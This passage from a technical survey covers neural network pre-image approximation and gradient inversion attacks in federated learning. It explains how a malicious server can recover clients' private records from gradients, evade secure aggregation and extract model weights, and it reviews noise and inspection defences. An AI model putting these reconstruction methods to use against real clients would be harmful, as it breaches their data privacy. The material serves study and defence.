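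An approximate answer takes much less time to compute than an exact one. For small collision-avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and produced 131 polytopes. PREMAP covered 91% of the same solution set with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues used neuron cuts on a network with six layers of 100 neurons that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They searched a small box around a known image for the inputs that the network still classified correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, two polytopes covered the whole solution set. At 0.07, it took 40 polytopes to cover 75%, and at 0.09 it took 563. When a central patch of just 4 × 4 pixels could take any value, 678 polytopes covered only 43%. The method can describe the inputs near a known image, but these results give no reason to think it could list all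 images that produce a given output.

### Choosing each cut by its expected benefit

In *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), the program chooses at every step whether to cut an input or a neuron. The networks use smooth polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. The program finds inner and outer approximations in a single run. It also uses the target to narrow the boxes, working backwards from the permitted outputs to the permitted sums in each neuron. It uses bisection, with 60 steps per search, to invert activation functions that only rise or only fall.

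Before each cut, BernBRS estimates how much each option would reduce the gap between the upper and lower formulas. Halving the range of one neuron's sum reduces that neuron's contribution to the gap by about three quarters. Halving the range of an input reduces every neuron's contribution, but only slightly if there are many inputs. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to the gap and depend equally on four inputs. An input cut reduces the gap by about 23 times one neuron's contribution, compared with 0.75 times for a neuron cut. With 400 neurons and 784 inputs, the figure for an input cut falls to about 0.5, so the neuron cut is better.

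Cutting a neuron's range in the middle is often wasteful, because the sum reaches its extremes only when all inputs take extreme values together. With 784 equally weighted inputs, the range of possible sums is about 97 times as wide as the standard deviation of the sum. BernBRS therefore restricts several neurons at once to within four standard deviations of their means, and puts the rare inputs outside these limits into separate parts. For ten neurons, this creates at most 21 parts, whereas cutting each neuron's range into three pieces would create 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

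Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers with four hidden layers, again in small boxes around known images. They chose targets that about half of each box met. The table shows the average share of the solution set that the inner approximation covered, for two versions of each classifier:

| Images | Version 1, 100 neurons per layer | Version 1, 500 per layer | Version 2, 100 per layer | Version 2, 500 per layer |
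|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 63% | 48% | 70% | 14% |
| Traffic signs | 43% | 37% | 16% | 6% |
| Objects and animals | 65% | 48% | 25% | 2% |

BernBRS made about 400 cuts per run. A comparison method that cuts only inputs had a similar amount of time and made a median of 4,095 cuts, but found no inner approximation in any of the 108 runs. If these cuts are spread evenly, they produce 4,096 boxes. Each box results from only 12 halvings, so nearly all of its 784 or more input ranges keep their full length.

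The low shares for wide networks are partly due to the limit on the number of cuts. On random networks with two inputs, the shares also fell with width and depth, but allowing up to 32,000 parts brought them back to 90%. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with PREMAP, which works only with ReLU networks, so the results do not show which program makes better cuts.

They also applied the method to TinyBERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained a polynomial network to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, then tested which words could replace one word of a review without changing the label. Of 6,321 candidate words across 43 reviews, BernBRS proved that 6,320 left the polynomial network's label unchanged. TinyBERT's label stayed the same for all 6,321, but the proof covers only the polynomial network. The certified replacements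 included "ruthless" for "brutal" in a positive review.

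## Recovering a batch of inputs from gradients

A threshold search finds one projection at a time, so recovering a hidden input with a thousand entries takes a thousand searches. In federated learning, each test can reveal much more because participants send gradients to the server. Once a threshold separates one input from the others, the gradients reveal all of that input's entries, so the server only has to separate the inputs along a single direction.

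In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, known as *clients*. Each client uses its own data to calculate how changing each weight and bias would affect the model's error, and returns these gradients. The server averages them, adjusts the model and starts the next round. This basic version is called FedSGD. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps and returns its adjusted model instead of gradients. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes FedAvg as the standard baseline.

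### One input from one ratio

Suppose a client computes its gradients on a single input x, which activates a first-layer neuron. Changing the neuron's weights or bias affects the error only through the sum w·x + b. Let c be the rate at which the error changes with this sum. Raising b raises the sum by the same amount, so the bias gradient is c. Raising the weight on the entry xᵢ raises the sum xᵢ times as fast, so the gradient for that weight is c·xᵢ. The gradient for all the weights together is c·x, and therefore

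x = weight gradient / bias gradient.

The server does not need to know c, the input's *contribution*, because c cancels in the division. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues point out in *All You Need Is Matplotlib* that this division takes almost no computing time. It fails only if c is zero or the neuron is inactive, because both gradients are then zero.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes a test on 27 photographs with a network whose first layer had eight neurons. The gradients of one neuron were enough to recover every photograph, with a rounding error of at most 0.00000006 per pixel. The test was deliberately narrow, in that each gradient came from a single photograph and the recovered image was the 64 × 64 version that the network had received, not the original.

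### Why a batch gives a mixture

Clients usually average their gradients over a batch of inputs. The weight gradient is then the sum of cⱼ·xⱼ over all inputs xⱼ that activate the neuron, and the bias gradient is the sum of their contributions cⱼ, which now include the division by the batch size. The ratio of the weight gradient to the bias gradient is a mixture of the active inputs, in which xⱼ has the coefficient cⱼ divided by the sum of all contributions.

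Suppose a neuron with weights (3, 4) receives two inputs, A = (2, 3) and B = (1, 1). A has projection 18 and contribution 0.2, and B has projection 7 and contribution 0.3.

| Threshold | Active inputs | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| 10 | A | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | (2, 3) |
| 5 | A and B | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.5 | (1.4, 1.8) |

The ratio is A at threshold 10 but matches neither input at threshold 5. But subtracting the gradients at 10 from those at 5 leaves (0.3, 0.3) and 0.3, and their ratio is (1, 1), which is B.

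The coefficients of a mixture add up to one. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this fact to narrow down where the inputs can lie. With two active inputs, the ratio must lie on the straight line through them, but it can fall outside the segment between them because contributions can be negative. If B's contribution were −0.1, the ratio at threshold 5 would be (3, 5).

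### Why one cut is not enough

The simplest way to avoid mixtures is to look for neurons that only one input activates. Boenisch and colleagues found that such neurons often occur by chance. With 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 photographs from the ImageNet dataset, they recovered about 21 images from an unmodified model. When the server changed the weights to make activations rarer, they recovered 45.

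This approach is limited because a hyperplane can separate an input from all the others only if the input is a corner of the batch's *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains the whole batch. For example, if a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 in three inputs, one cut on that feature can separate 1 or 3 from the other values, but not 2.

Diana and colleagues use known results on random points to bound the expected number of corners for n inputs with d features:

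- For points spread uniformly in a ball, it is at most on the order of n^((d−1)/(d+1)).
- For a cube, it is at most on the order of (log n)^(d−1).
- For normally distributed points, it is at most on the order of (log n)^((d−1)/2).

With two features and points in a disc, the first bound is n^(1/3), so a batch a thousand times larger has about ten times as many recoverable inputs. For any fixed d, the fraction of inputs that are recoverable tends to zero as the batch grows.

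The limit is severe for tables with few columns but matters less for images. With 100 features, the exponent in the first bound is already 0.98. An ImageNet picture in the experiments by Diana and colleagues has 150,528 colour values, and 1,024 points in general position in that many dimensions are all corners. Yet the single-cut attack by Boenisch and colleagues recovered 0.4% of a batch of 1,024 images in one round, compared with 56% of a batch of 32. The lower rate must have another cause, most likely that a random cut through a large batch rarely leaves exactly one image active.

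### Searching with parallel cuts

In the search by Diana and colleagues, all neurons in the first layer have the same weights but different thresholds, so their boundaries are parallel hyperplanes that divide the input space into strips. Two of these hyperplanes can isolate any input whose projection onto the shared weight vector differs from those of all the other inputs, even if it falls between them.

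The task is now the same as finding many switching points on one line, with inputs in place of neurons. The gradients change whenever the threshold passes an input's projection. If the ratio is the same at both borders of a strip, the server treats the strip as empty and discards it. It splits the remaining strips again each round until they are no wider than ε. It then recovers the inputs in the order they become active, subtracting the known inputs from each new mixture.

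Several inputs in a strip can cancel, just as several neurons can. If a strip contains (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) with contributions 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, they add nothing to either gradient, and the strip looks empty. This requires an exact relation between at least three distinct inputs. Two inputs cancel in the bias gradient only if their contributions are equal and opposite, and then they cancel in the weight gradient only if the inputs are identical.

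The subtraction requires each input's contribution to stay the same at every threshold where the input is active. If A's contribution in the example rose from 0.2 to 0.21 between the two tests, subtracting would leave (0.32, 0.33) and 0.31, and the server would get about (1.03, 1.06) instead of (1, 1). An honest server does not control the whole model, but Diana and colleagues show that a server that does can keep contributions nearly constant in any classification task.

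### How many rounds the search takes

Let W be the length of the interval that contains all projections, N the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. The first round cuts the interval into strips of width W/N. At most n strips contain an input, so if N is at least n, each of them gets at least ⌊N/n⌋ tests in every later round, where the brackets mean rounding down. The strips therefore become narrower by a factor of at least ⌊N/n⌋ + 1 each time. Diana and colleagues conclude that the search needs at most

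⌈log(W/(Nε)) / log(⌊N/n⌋ + 1)⌉ + 1

rounds. They call the analysis tight because some batches do need this many rounds, but this does not rule out a faster method.

For 1,000 neurons, 100 inputs and W/ε = 10⁹, recovery takes at most 7 rounds, or 7,000 tests. Splitting each strip once per round would take at most 2,427 tests, but 30 rounds. With 1,000 inputs instead of 100, the bound rises to 21 rounds because each strip may get only one test per round.

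The server must also choose an ε smaller than the minimum gap between projections. Diana and colleagues suggest ε = δ/(d³n²), where δ is the smallest distance between any two inputs. They describe their reasoning as an intuition, and the rule is very cautious. For 4,096 inputs with 561 features, ε would be about δ divided by 3 × 10¹⁵, close to the limit of what 64-bit numbers can resolve. For a random direction of length 1, ε = δ/(√d n²) would already keep the chance of any two projections lying closer than ε below about 40%. Both rules require the server to know δ. In their experiments, Diana and colleagues set no ε and kept testing until the rounds ran out.

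### Results on images and sensor data

Diana and colleagues compared their search with the single-cut attack, which they repeated with new random cuts in every round. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method recovered almost perfectly, using 1,000 neurons and 32-bit numbers:

| Batch size | Search, 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Single cuts, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
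| 32 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 82.8% | 100% | 100% | 66.4% |
| 512 | 0.2% | 36.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 21.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 14.8% | 86.1% | 99.7% | 3.3% |

The first round recovered about one image per batch, whatever the batch size. This is probably because the starting interval covers the projections of every possible image, and those of real images occupy a small part of it. With 64-bit numbers, the search recovered every batch completely within 10 rounds.

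The second dataset, HARUS, contains smartphone sensor readings from people doing everyday activities, with 561 features per record. Here the batch had 4,096 records, so every layer tested had fewer neurons than there were inputs, and the bound on rounds did not apply:

| Neurons | Search, 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | 50 rounds | Single cuts, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 42.5% | 0.4% |
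| 500 | 9.3% | 38.0% | 88.4% | 97.8% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 31.9% | 70.9% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 64.8% | 93.2% | 99.98% | 100% | 3.6% |

Three of these results come from 5,000 tests each. The search found 42.5% of the records with 100 neurons and 50 rounds, 38.0% with 500 neurons and 10 rounds, and 31.9% with 1,000 neurons and 5 rounds. Splitting the same number of tests into ten times as many rounds helped only moderately. The choice of cuts mattered far more, since 100,000 random single cuts recovered 3.6%.

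Adding up to three more hidden layers made almost no difference to the results on ImageNet. The search still recovered over 98% of a batch of 512 small images when the network had convolutional layers before the first fully connected one.

### When a strip holds two inputs

A change in the gradients shows that a strip contains at least one input, but not how many. The search therefore wastes tests splitting strips that already hold only one. If two projections are less than ε apart, it also stops too early and returns a mixture of inputs as if it were a single input, an error that is hard to spot in tabular data.

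*No More Guessing*, an April 2026 paper by the same research group, solves both problems with a test that counts the inputs in a strip. The server subtracts the weight gradient at one border of the strip from the gradient at the other to get a vector that mixes only the inputs inside. In the next round, it tests the borders again and at least one threshold between them, then computes a vector for each part of the strip. The test requires the contributions to vary randomly between rounds, whereas the older search needs them to stay constant.

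If every part holds at most one input, the old vector must be a weighted sum of the new ones. In the example, the strip between thresholds 5 and 20 contains A and B, and its vector is (0.7, 0.9). Suppose the contributions in the next round are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B.

- A cut at 10 separates the inputs. The vectors of the two parts are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 1.2), and the old vector is 3 times the first plus 0.5 times the second.
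- A cut at 19 leaves both inputs in the same part, with the vector (0.9, 1.3). No multiple of this is (0.7, 0.9), so the server knows that it has to split further.

When the test succeeds, the number of non-zero vectors equals the number of inputs. The server can then recover each input from the weight and bias gradients of its part and stop splitting that strip. *No More Guessing* proves that the test wrongly succeeds with probability zero if the inputs in the strip are linearly independent and the contributions vary continuously. Inputs cannot be linearly independent if a strip has more of them than there are features, which could matter for tables with few columns.

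The paper compares the methods on 2,048 census records, using 1,000 neurons. The new search recovered all the records in 11 rounds, had certified every one by round 12, and returned no false records. The older search took 20 rounds, even though it was given the exact minimum gap as ε. It was ahead between rounds 2 and 8 because the new search uses some of its tests for certification, but many of the older search's results were wrong. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

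When ε was 0.0001, larger than the minimum gap, about 8% of the older search's results on the census data were false, no matter how long the search ran. On house sales in King County, where the records lie closer together, it found at most 1,000 correct records and about 420 false ones. A very small ε avoids these errors but makes the search slower. On the census data, with an ε small enough to be safe for any batch, the older search needed at least twice as many rounds as the new one.

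The certificate does not protect against rounding errors. On HARUS, neither search recovered the whole batch, even with 64-bit numbers.

### Peeling inputs from a single round

Both searches need the same client to return gradients on the same data in several rounds. This may be realistic for a hospital, but a phone might take part only once. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers many inputs from a single round by removing each recovered input from the other mixtures.

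Peeling can recover the feature values 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example using three neurons with thresholds 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Only 3 activates the first neuron, so the ratio of that neuron's gradients gives 3. Subtracting the contribution of 3 from the second neuron's gradients leaves that of 2, and subtracting the contributions of both from the third neuron's gradients leaves that of 1. No single cut could isolate the middle value, but it becomes an outer value once 3 is removed, so the convex-hull limit does not apply to peeling. Luby transform codes use the same principle to rebuild a message from sums of random subsets of its parts.

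The server can calculate the contributions, so they do not have to stay constant. It runs a candidate input through its own copy of the model and predicts the bias gradient for each possible label. If the prediction for one label matches the observed value, the server has found the label and confirmed that the candidate is a real input. If the candidate is a mixture of inputs, generally none of the predictions match. This check is essential because subtracting a false input would corrupt everything recovered after it.

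Peeling stops when every remaining neuron is active for at least two unknown inputs or for none. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 inputs, and then no neuron isolated another input. Peeling recovers unusual images first, often ones darker than the rest, because they activate neurons that few other images activate.

How far peeling gets without any manipulation depends strongly on the data. The table shows average recovery rates for a passive server, which sends an ordinary, randomly initialised network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer:

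| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi emphasise the high recovery rates for batches of up to 128, but these rates clearly do not hold for all image data. Recovery drops sharply for larger batches, which is typical of a chain reaction that needs enough isolated inputs to continue.

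An active server can keep the peeling process going longer by choosing thresholds so that some neurons respond to one or two inputs and others to many. When the server had a batch of similar data to calibrate these thresholds, peeling recovered every record in HARUS batches of up to 512, and 80% of a batch of 600. Without such data, it recovered about 11% of a batch of 300.

Earlier passive methods reached smaller batches. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) was the first to recover whole batches exactly, with up to about 25 ImageNet pictures. It also showed that much larger batches are possible in theory, but only with exponential computing time. *SPEAR++* (2025) reduces the computing time, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 inputs for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

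### Conditions for the strip searches

The strip searches require a server that actively changes the model and clients that use the model without checking it. The layer under attack must be fully connected, and any layers before it must pass on enough information about the input. Each client must return one gradient for its whole batch.

*No More Guessing* tests what happens when clients take several training steps before replying, as in FedAvg. The neurons' boundaries then move during the round, so inputs can cross from one strip to another. For a client with 1,024 records, the search had the following results after 30 rounds:

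| Local training per round | Correct records | False records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass in batches of 512 | 804 | 182 |
| 1 pass in batches of 128 | 560 | 18 |
| 5 passes in batches of 128 | 259 | 27 |

Even the least successful of these runs exposed a quarter of the data, but the certificates were no longer reliable. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cautions that many published attacks depend on simplified networks or idealised training that differ from real deployments. This applies to the strip searches too, since their best results come from small, fully connected networks and full-batch gradients. But such networks are common for tabular data, so the results are more relevant to models trained on medical or financial records than to large image models.

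### Defences

In *secure aggregation*, clients use cryptography to add up their updates, so the server sees only the total. Diana and colleagues argue that their search could still recover the data, because the total is the gradient of a larger batch. If 128 clients have 32 records each, the batch contains 4,096 records, a size the search handled in 50 rounds on HARUS. The server would not learn which client each record came from, and every client would have to take part in every round.

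A malicious server may also be able to single out one client. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) explains that the server can send different models to different clients and infer one client's data from the sum of their updates. Boenisch and colleagues write that the server could also fill a round with fake clients it controls, leaving only one real update in the sum.

Clients can prevent the first of these tricks by checking that they all received the same model. The protocol in *NOMAI* (2026) makes this comparison before any computation starts and aborts if the models differ. Boenisch and colleagues suggest publishing a commitment to the model's weights, which every client can compare with its own copy. But these checks do not detect a manipulated model sent to every client, and the strip searches work with such a model. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data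 Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that at least one other attack gets around ordinary secure aggregation in the same way. Its own version of secure aggregation is meant to stop attacks that exploit updates that are mostly zeros.

Inspecting the model is more promising. Carletti and colleagues showed that clients can often distinguish a manipulated model from the product of earlier training, which Boenisch and colleagues had believed impossible. Clients can do this by looking for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the error or gradients. These checks detected four recent attacks without any change to the training protocol. One of the four gives all neurons in a layer the same weights and different thresholds, as the strip searches do, so a similar check should expose these searches too. *Hear No Evil* (2025) concludes that such attacks pose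 no serious threat to practical systems that use suitable detection. Inspection cannot reveal a passive server, however, because it does not manipulate the model.

Boenisch and colleagues also recommend large batches and layers that discard information, such as pooling. Large batches defend well against passive peeling, which recovered less than a quarter of each batch of 256 in the table above. However, an active server can compensate for them by running more rounds. According to Diana and colleagues, the only robust defence against their search is for each client to add noise to its own update.

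## Unreliable answers and limited numerical precision

The query counts so far assume that every answer is correct. Measurement noise can make an answer wrong, and rounding limits how precisely an observer can place a test. A client in federated learning may also add noise on purpose.

### One wrong answer

Plain halving cannot recover from a wrong answer. For example, ReLU(2x − 0.6) switches on at x = 0.3. If an observer searching [0, 1] for this point is wrongly told that the neuron is inactive at 0.5, she keeps [0.5, 1] and ends up near 0.5, even if every later answer is correct.

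A single error at step j shifts the result by at most about L/2ʲ, so early errors can shift it the most. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, a search of 20 tests is free of errors only 12% of the time.

The simplest fix is to repeat each test and take the majority answer. If each test is run 11 times, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so the whole search fails about 0.6% of the time. The search then takes 220 queries instead of 20.

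*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that uses fewer queries by repeating a test only until one answer leads the other by a fixed margin. For p = 0.1 and a margin of four, the leading answer is wrong once in 6,562 cases, and a test takes five queries on average. The search then needs about 100 queries and fails 0.3% of the time.

Both rules make the observer almost certain of each cut before she moves on. This wastes queries, because later tests would have exposed many of the errors anyway.

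### Keeping a probability for every interval

A Bayesian search never discards an interval completely. The observer starts by dividing the line into cells of equal probability, and always tests the point with half the total probability on each side. If each answer is wrong with probability p, she then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 2(1 − p) and those on the other side by 2p. For p = 0.1, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2.

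Here is the search for 0.3 again, with the same wrong first answer:

| Test at | Answer | Probability that the switching point is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | inactive (wrong) | 10% |
| 0.722 | active | 18% |
| 0.599 | active | 32% |
| 0.530 | active | 58% |

Three correct answers make the lower half more likely again, and the next test is at 0.43. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (2016) notes that the tested points approach the true one exponentially fast when the error probability is fixed. The observer must know p to perform the update. If she does not, she can use the method in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017), which repeats each test several times and estimates the error probability from the answers.

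### The price of a fixed error probability

The same factors give the number of queries. Each answer multiplies the probability of the correct cell by 1.8 in nine cases out of ten and by 0.2 in the tenth. The average gain in its base-2 logarithm is

0.9·log₂ 1.8 + 0.1·log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits.

If L/ε is 2²⁰, the correct cell starts with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and has to approach 1. That is a gain of 20 bits, which takes 20/0.531, or about 38, queries. In general, the gain per answer is 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the *binary entropy*. The search therefore takes about

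log₂(L/ε) / (1 − H(p))

queries, compared with log₂(L/ε) without noise.

No method can do much better when failures are rare. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, and H(p) of it only reflects whether an error occurred. At most 1 − H(p) bits remain to describe the switching point, a limit that information theorists call the *capacity* of a noisy channel. It falls quickly as the answers approach coin flips:

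| Error probability | Bits per answer | Queries for L/ε = 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 106 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 689 |
| 0.49 | 0.0003 | about 69,000 |

A small risk of failure costs extra. Gu and Xu prove that to find the right one of n cells with a failure probability of at most δ, an observer needs an average of

(1 − δ)·log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2·log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p)·log₂((1 − p)/p))

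queries, up to a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. The second term corresponds to checking both borders of the final cell. The factor 1 − δ appears because a method may give up immediately in a share δ of all searches. For 2²⁰ cells and p = 0.1, the formula gives 43 queries for a failure probability of 1%, and 53 for one in a million. These numbers omit smaller terms. A method that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974 guarantees an average of at most 56 queries for 1%, if all cells are equally likely.

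Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, allow the error probability to differ from query to query. The observer only has to find a place where the probability of the answer "active" is within a chosen margin of a target, such as one half. Let C be the capacity when every answer's probability lies exactly this margin above or below the target. Their method needs log₂(n)/C queries plus lower-order terms. They also prove that if the margin does not shrink too fast as n grows, every method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ must use almost log₂(n)/C queries with probability nearly 1 − δ. Their method attains the constant 1/C for large n, provided that δ does not shrink as fast as a power of 1/n. For smaller δ, its query count stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

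The smaller terms matter in practice. In experiments with a margin of 0.1, where answers were typically wrong 40% of the time, the method beat simple repetition only above about 1,000 cells. With a billion cells, it needed 2.3 times fewer queries than repetition. A step that is negligible in the theory used 28% of the queries. An older method based on backtracking took more than 2.9 million queries for 1,000 cells, while the others needed fewer than 6,000.

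Noise also makes a search harder to hide from an eavesdropper. Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier strategies for hiding a search require the searcher to be certain, after a few queries, that a small interval contains the target, and she can never be certain of this when answers are noisy. They give a strategy for noisy answers and show that its query count is optimal up to a factor that depends on the noise level.

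### Errors that grow near the threshold

A fixed error probability is a good model for errors that arise after the neuron compares its sum with the threshold, for example in transmission. If noise enters the sum itself, tests near the threshold become less reliable. Suppose the sum 2x − 0.6 contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A test at 0.4 gives the correct answer 97.7% of the time, but a test at 0.301 only 50.8% of the time. To match the reliability of one test at 0.4, the observer must take the majority answer from about 15,700 tests at 0.301, or about 1.6 million at 0.3001.

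*Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* describes its results as the first for answers that approach coin flips at the threshold. Later papers describe how fast this happens with an exponent κ. At distance r from the threshold, the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to r^(κ−1). *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) explains that when κ = 1, the probability of a given answer jumps at the threshold, so answers stay informative however close the test is. Normally distributed noise in the sum gives κ = 2.

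The exponent κ determines how many queries the search needs. If an answer is correct with probability ½ + γ for a small γ, it carries about 2.9γ² bits. At distance ε, γ is proportional to ε^(κ−1), so telling the two sides apart takes on the order of 1/γ², or ε^(−(2κ−2)), answers. Earlier steps of the search need fewer answers. For κ = 2, each halving needs four times as many as the one before, so the last halving accounts for three quarters of the total. Ramdas and Singh (2015) confirm in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and give a method that achieves it without knowing κ.

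| κ | Adaptive queries | Queries fixed in advance | Adaptive cost of one more decimal digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(1/ε) | 1/ε | a constant number of queries |
| 1.5 | 1/ε | 1/ε² | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ | 10,000 times as many |

When κ is above 1, fixed querying takes about 1/ε times as many queries as adaptive querying, because only a fraction of about ε of the fixed queries fall within ε of the threshold. The advantage of adaptive querying is therefore no longer exponential.

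Inaccurate inputs have a similar effect. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues, 2015) considers queries that land at a random point within σ of the intended one. This turns a jump at the threshold into a ramp of width 2σ. Splitting works normally until the interval is about as short as σ, but then the error after n queries falls only like σ/√n. With σ = 0.01, reaching a precision of 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 queries, whereas without noise seven halvings would be enough to get from 0.01 to 0.0001.

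For κ above 2, the formula by Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues suggests that more jitter helps, because it smooths out the flat stretch around the threshold. But this result relies on the answer probabilities being symmetric about the threshold over a distance of σ, which is a stronger assumption for larger σ.

Locatelli and colleagues estimate a curved boundary in d dimensions by searching along many parallel lines. For a boundary of limited steepness, the method needs about ε^(−(d−1)) lines and about ε^(−(2κ−2)) queries on each. With κ = 2 and three dimensions, the total number of queries grows like 1/ε⁴. An observer who knows that a boundary is flat, as in a network's first layer, avoids most of these queries because d points determine it.

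### Where rounding stops the search

Computers store most network parameters as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a limited number of binary digits. The spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Once the two ends of an interval are neighbours, no number lies between them and halving has to stop. The table includes bfloat16, a 16-bit format that trades digits for a wider range:

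| Format | Spacing near 0.3 | Spacing near 1,000 | Halvings of [0, 1] to reach the spacing at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.002 | 4 | 9 |
| 16-bit | 0.00024 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 32-bit | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 | 25 |
| 64-bit | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹³ | 54 |

The enclave attack by Spielman and colleagues, which stopped gaining accuracy after about 30 halvings, targeted a function that works with 32-bit numbers.

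Ramdas and Singh note that the search keeps its logarithmic speed if rounding never changes a sign. But a neuron adds many products and may round after each addition. With 16-bit arithmetic, a running total near 10 changes in steps of 0.0078. A neuron with a threshold of 10 can therefore end up in the wrong state when its true sum is within a few thousandths of 10. Repeating the test with the same input normally produces the same rounding error, so the observer has to vary the input slightly.

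An observer who compares slopes runs into trouble earlier, because she divides a small difference between two rounded outputs by a small step. For outputs between 1 and 2 and a step of 0.001, rounding can change the slope by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 in 32-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error can reach 1, as large as many of the slopes she wants to measure. A step of 0.1 would reduce this error to 0.01, but longer steps are more likely to cross another neuron's boundary. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes this trade-off even for 64-bit numbers. It adds that small errors in the recovered weights grow in deeper layers, where a true zero becomes harder to distinguish from a rounding error.

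This explains why published extractions have mostly relied on high precision. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) calls 64-bit parameters the usual case. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) includes a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits in the recovered layers, but only up to the number format's limit. Qaiss and colleagues considered such attacks inapplicable to the networks they studied, partly because those networks compute with 16-bit numbers.

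More recently, Abad and colleagues tried to recover weights using less numerical precision. When one neuron switches, the gradients of all the network's outputs change by multiples of the same weight vector. For a neuron with weights (2, 1), three outputs might change by (6, 3), (−2, −1) and (1, 0.5). Abad and colleagues combine these changes into one estimate of the vector's direction, which takes no extra queries because each query returns every output. This gave better weights than using a single output, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic. They also tried measuring slopes over longer steps, but at low precision this could make the estimates worse, because their check did not always detect when a step had crossed a boundary.

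*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) attacks one block of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, without using the line search. In 16-bit formats, rounding noise hides the differences between nearby outputs. The block also rescales its inputs before they reach the ReLU neurons, so the observer cannot move those neurons' inputs along a straight line. The attack instead trains a wider ReLU network to imitate the observed outputs, then uses that network's hyperplanes as the starting point for a copy of the right size. Some forms of extraction may therefore still be possible when precision is too low for the usual search for switching points.

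### Noise as a defence

Clients in federated learning can deliberately make answers unreliable by adding noise to their gradients. The usual standard for such noise is *differential privacy*, which requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, apart from a tiny allowance. Anyone who sees the result can therefore learn little from it about a single record, whatever else they know. To achieve this, a client typically scales each record's gradient down to a maximum length if it is longer, sums the gradients, and adds random noise proportional to that maximum.

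In the batch attacks of the last section, the server discards a strip if the gradients at its two borders are the same. With noise, the gradients differ even when the strip is empty. Suppose a strip contains at most one record, which would add 0.2 to the bias gradient, and the noise on each gradient has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the borders then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and its mean is 0.2 if the strip is occupied and 0 if it is empty. If both cases are equally likely and the server guesses "occupied" whenever the difference exceeds 0.1, it is right only 53% of the time.

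The server can win back some certainty by averaging over many rounds, if the client keeps returning gradients on the same data with fresh noise. Averaging over R rounds divides the noise by √R:

| Rounds | Correct guesses about one strip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 400 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% |

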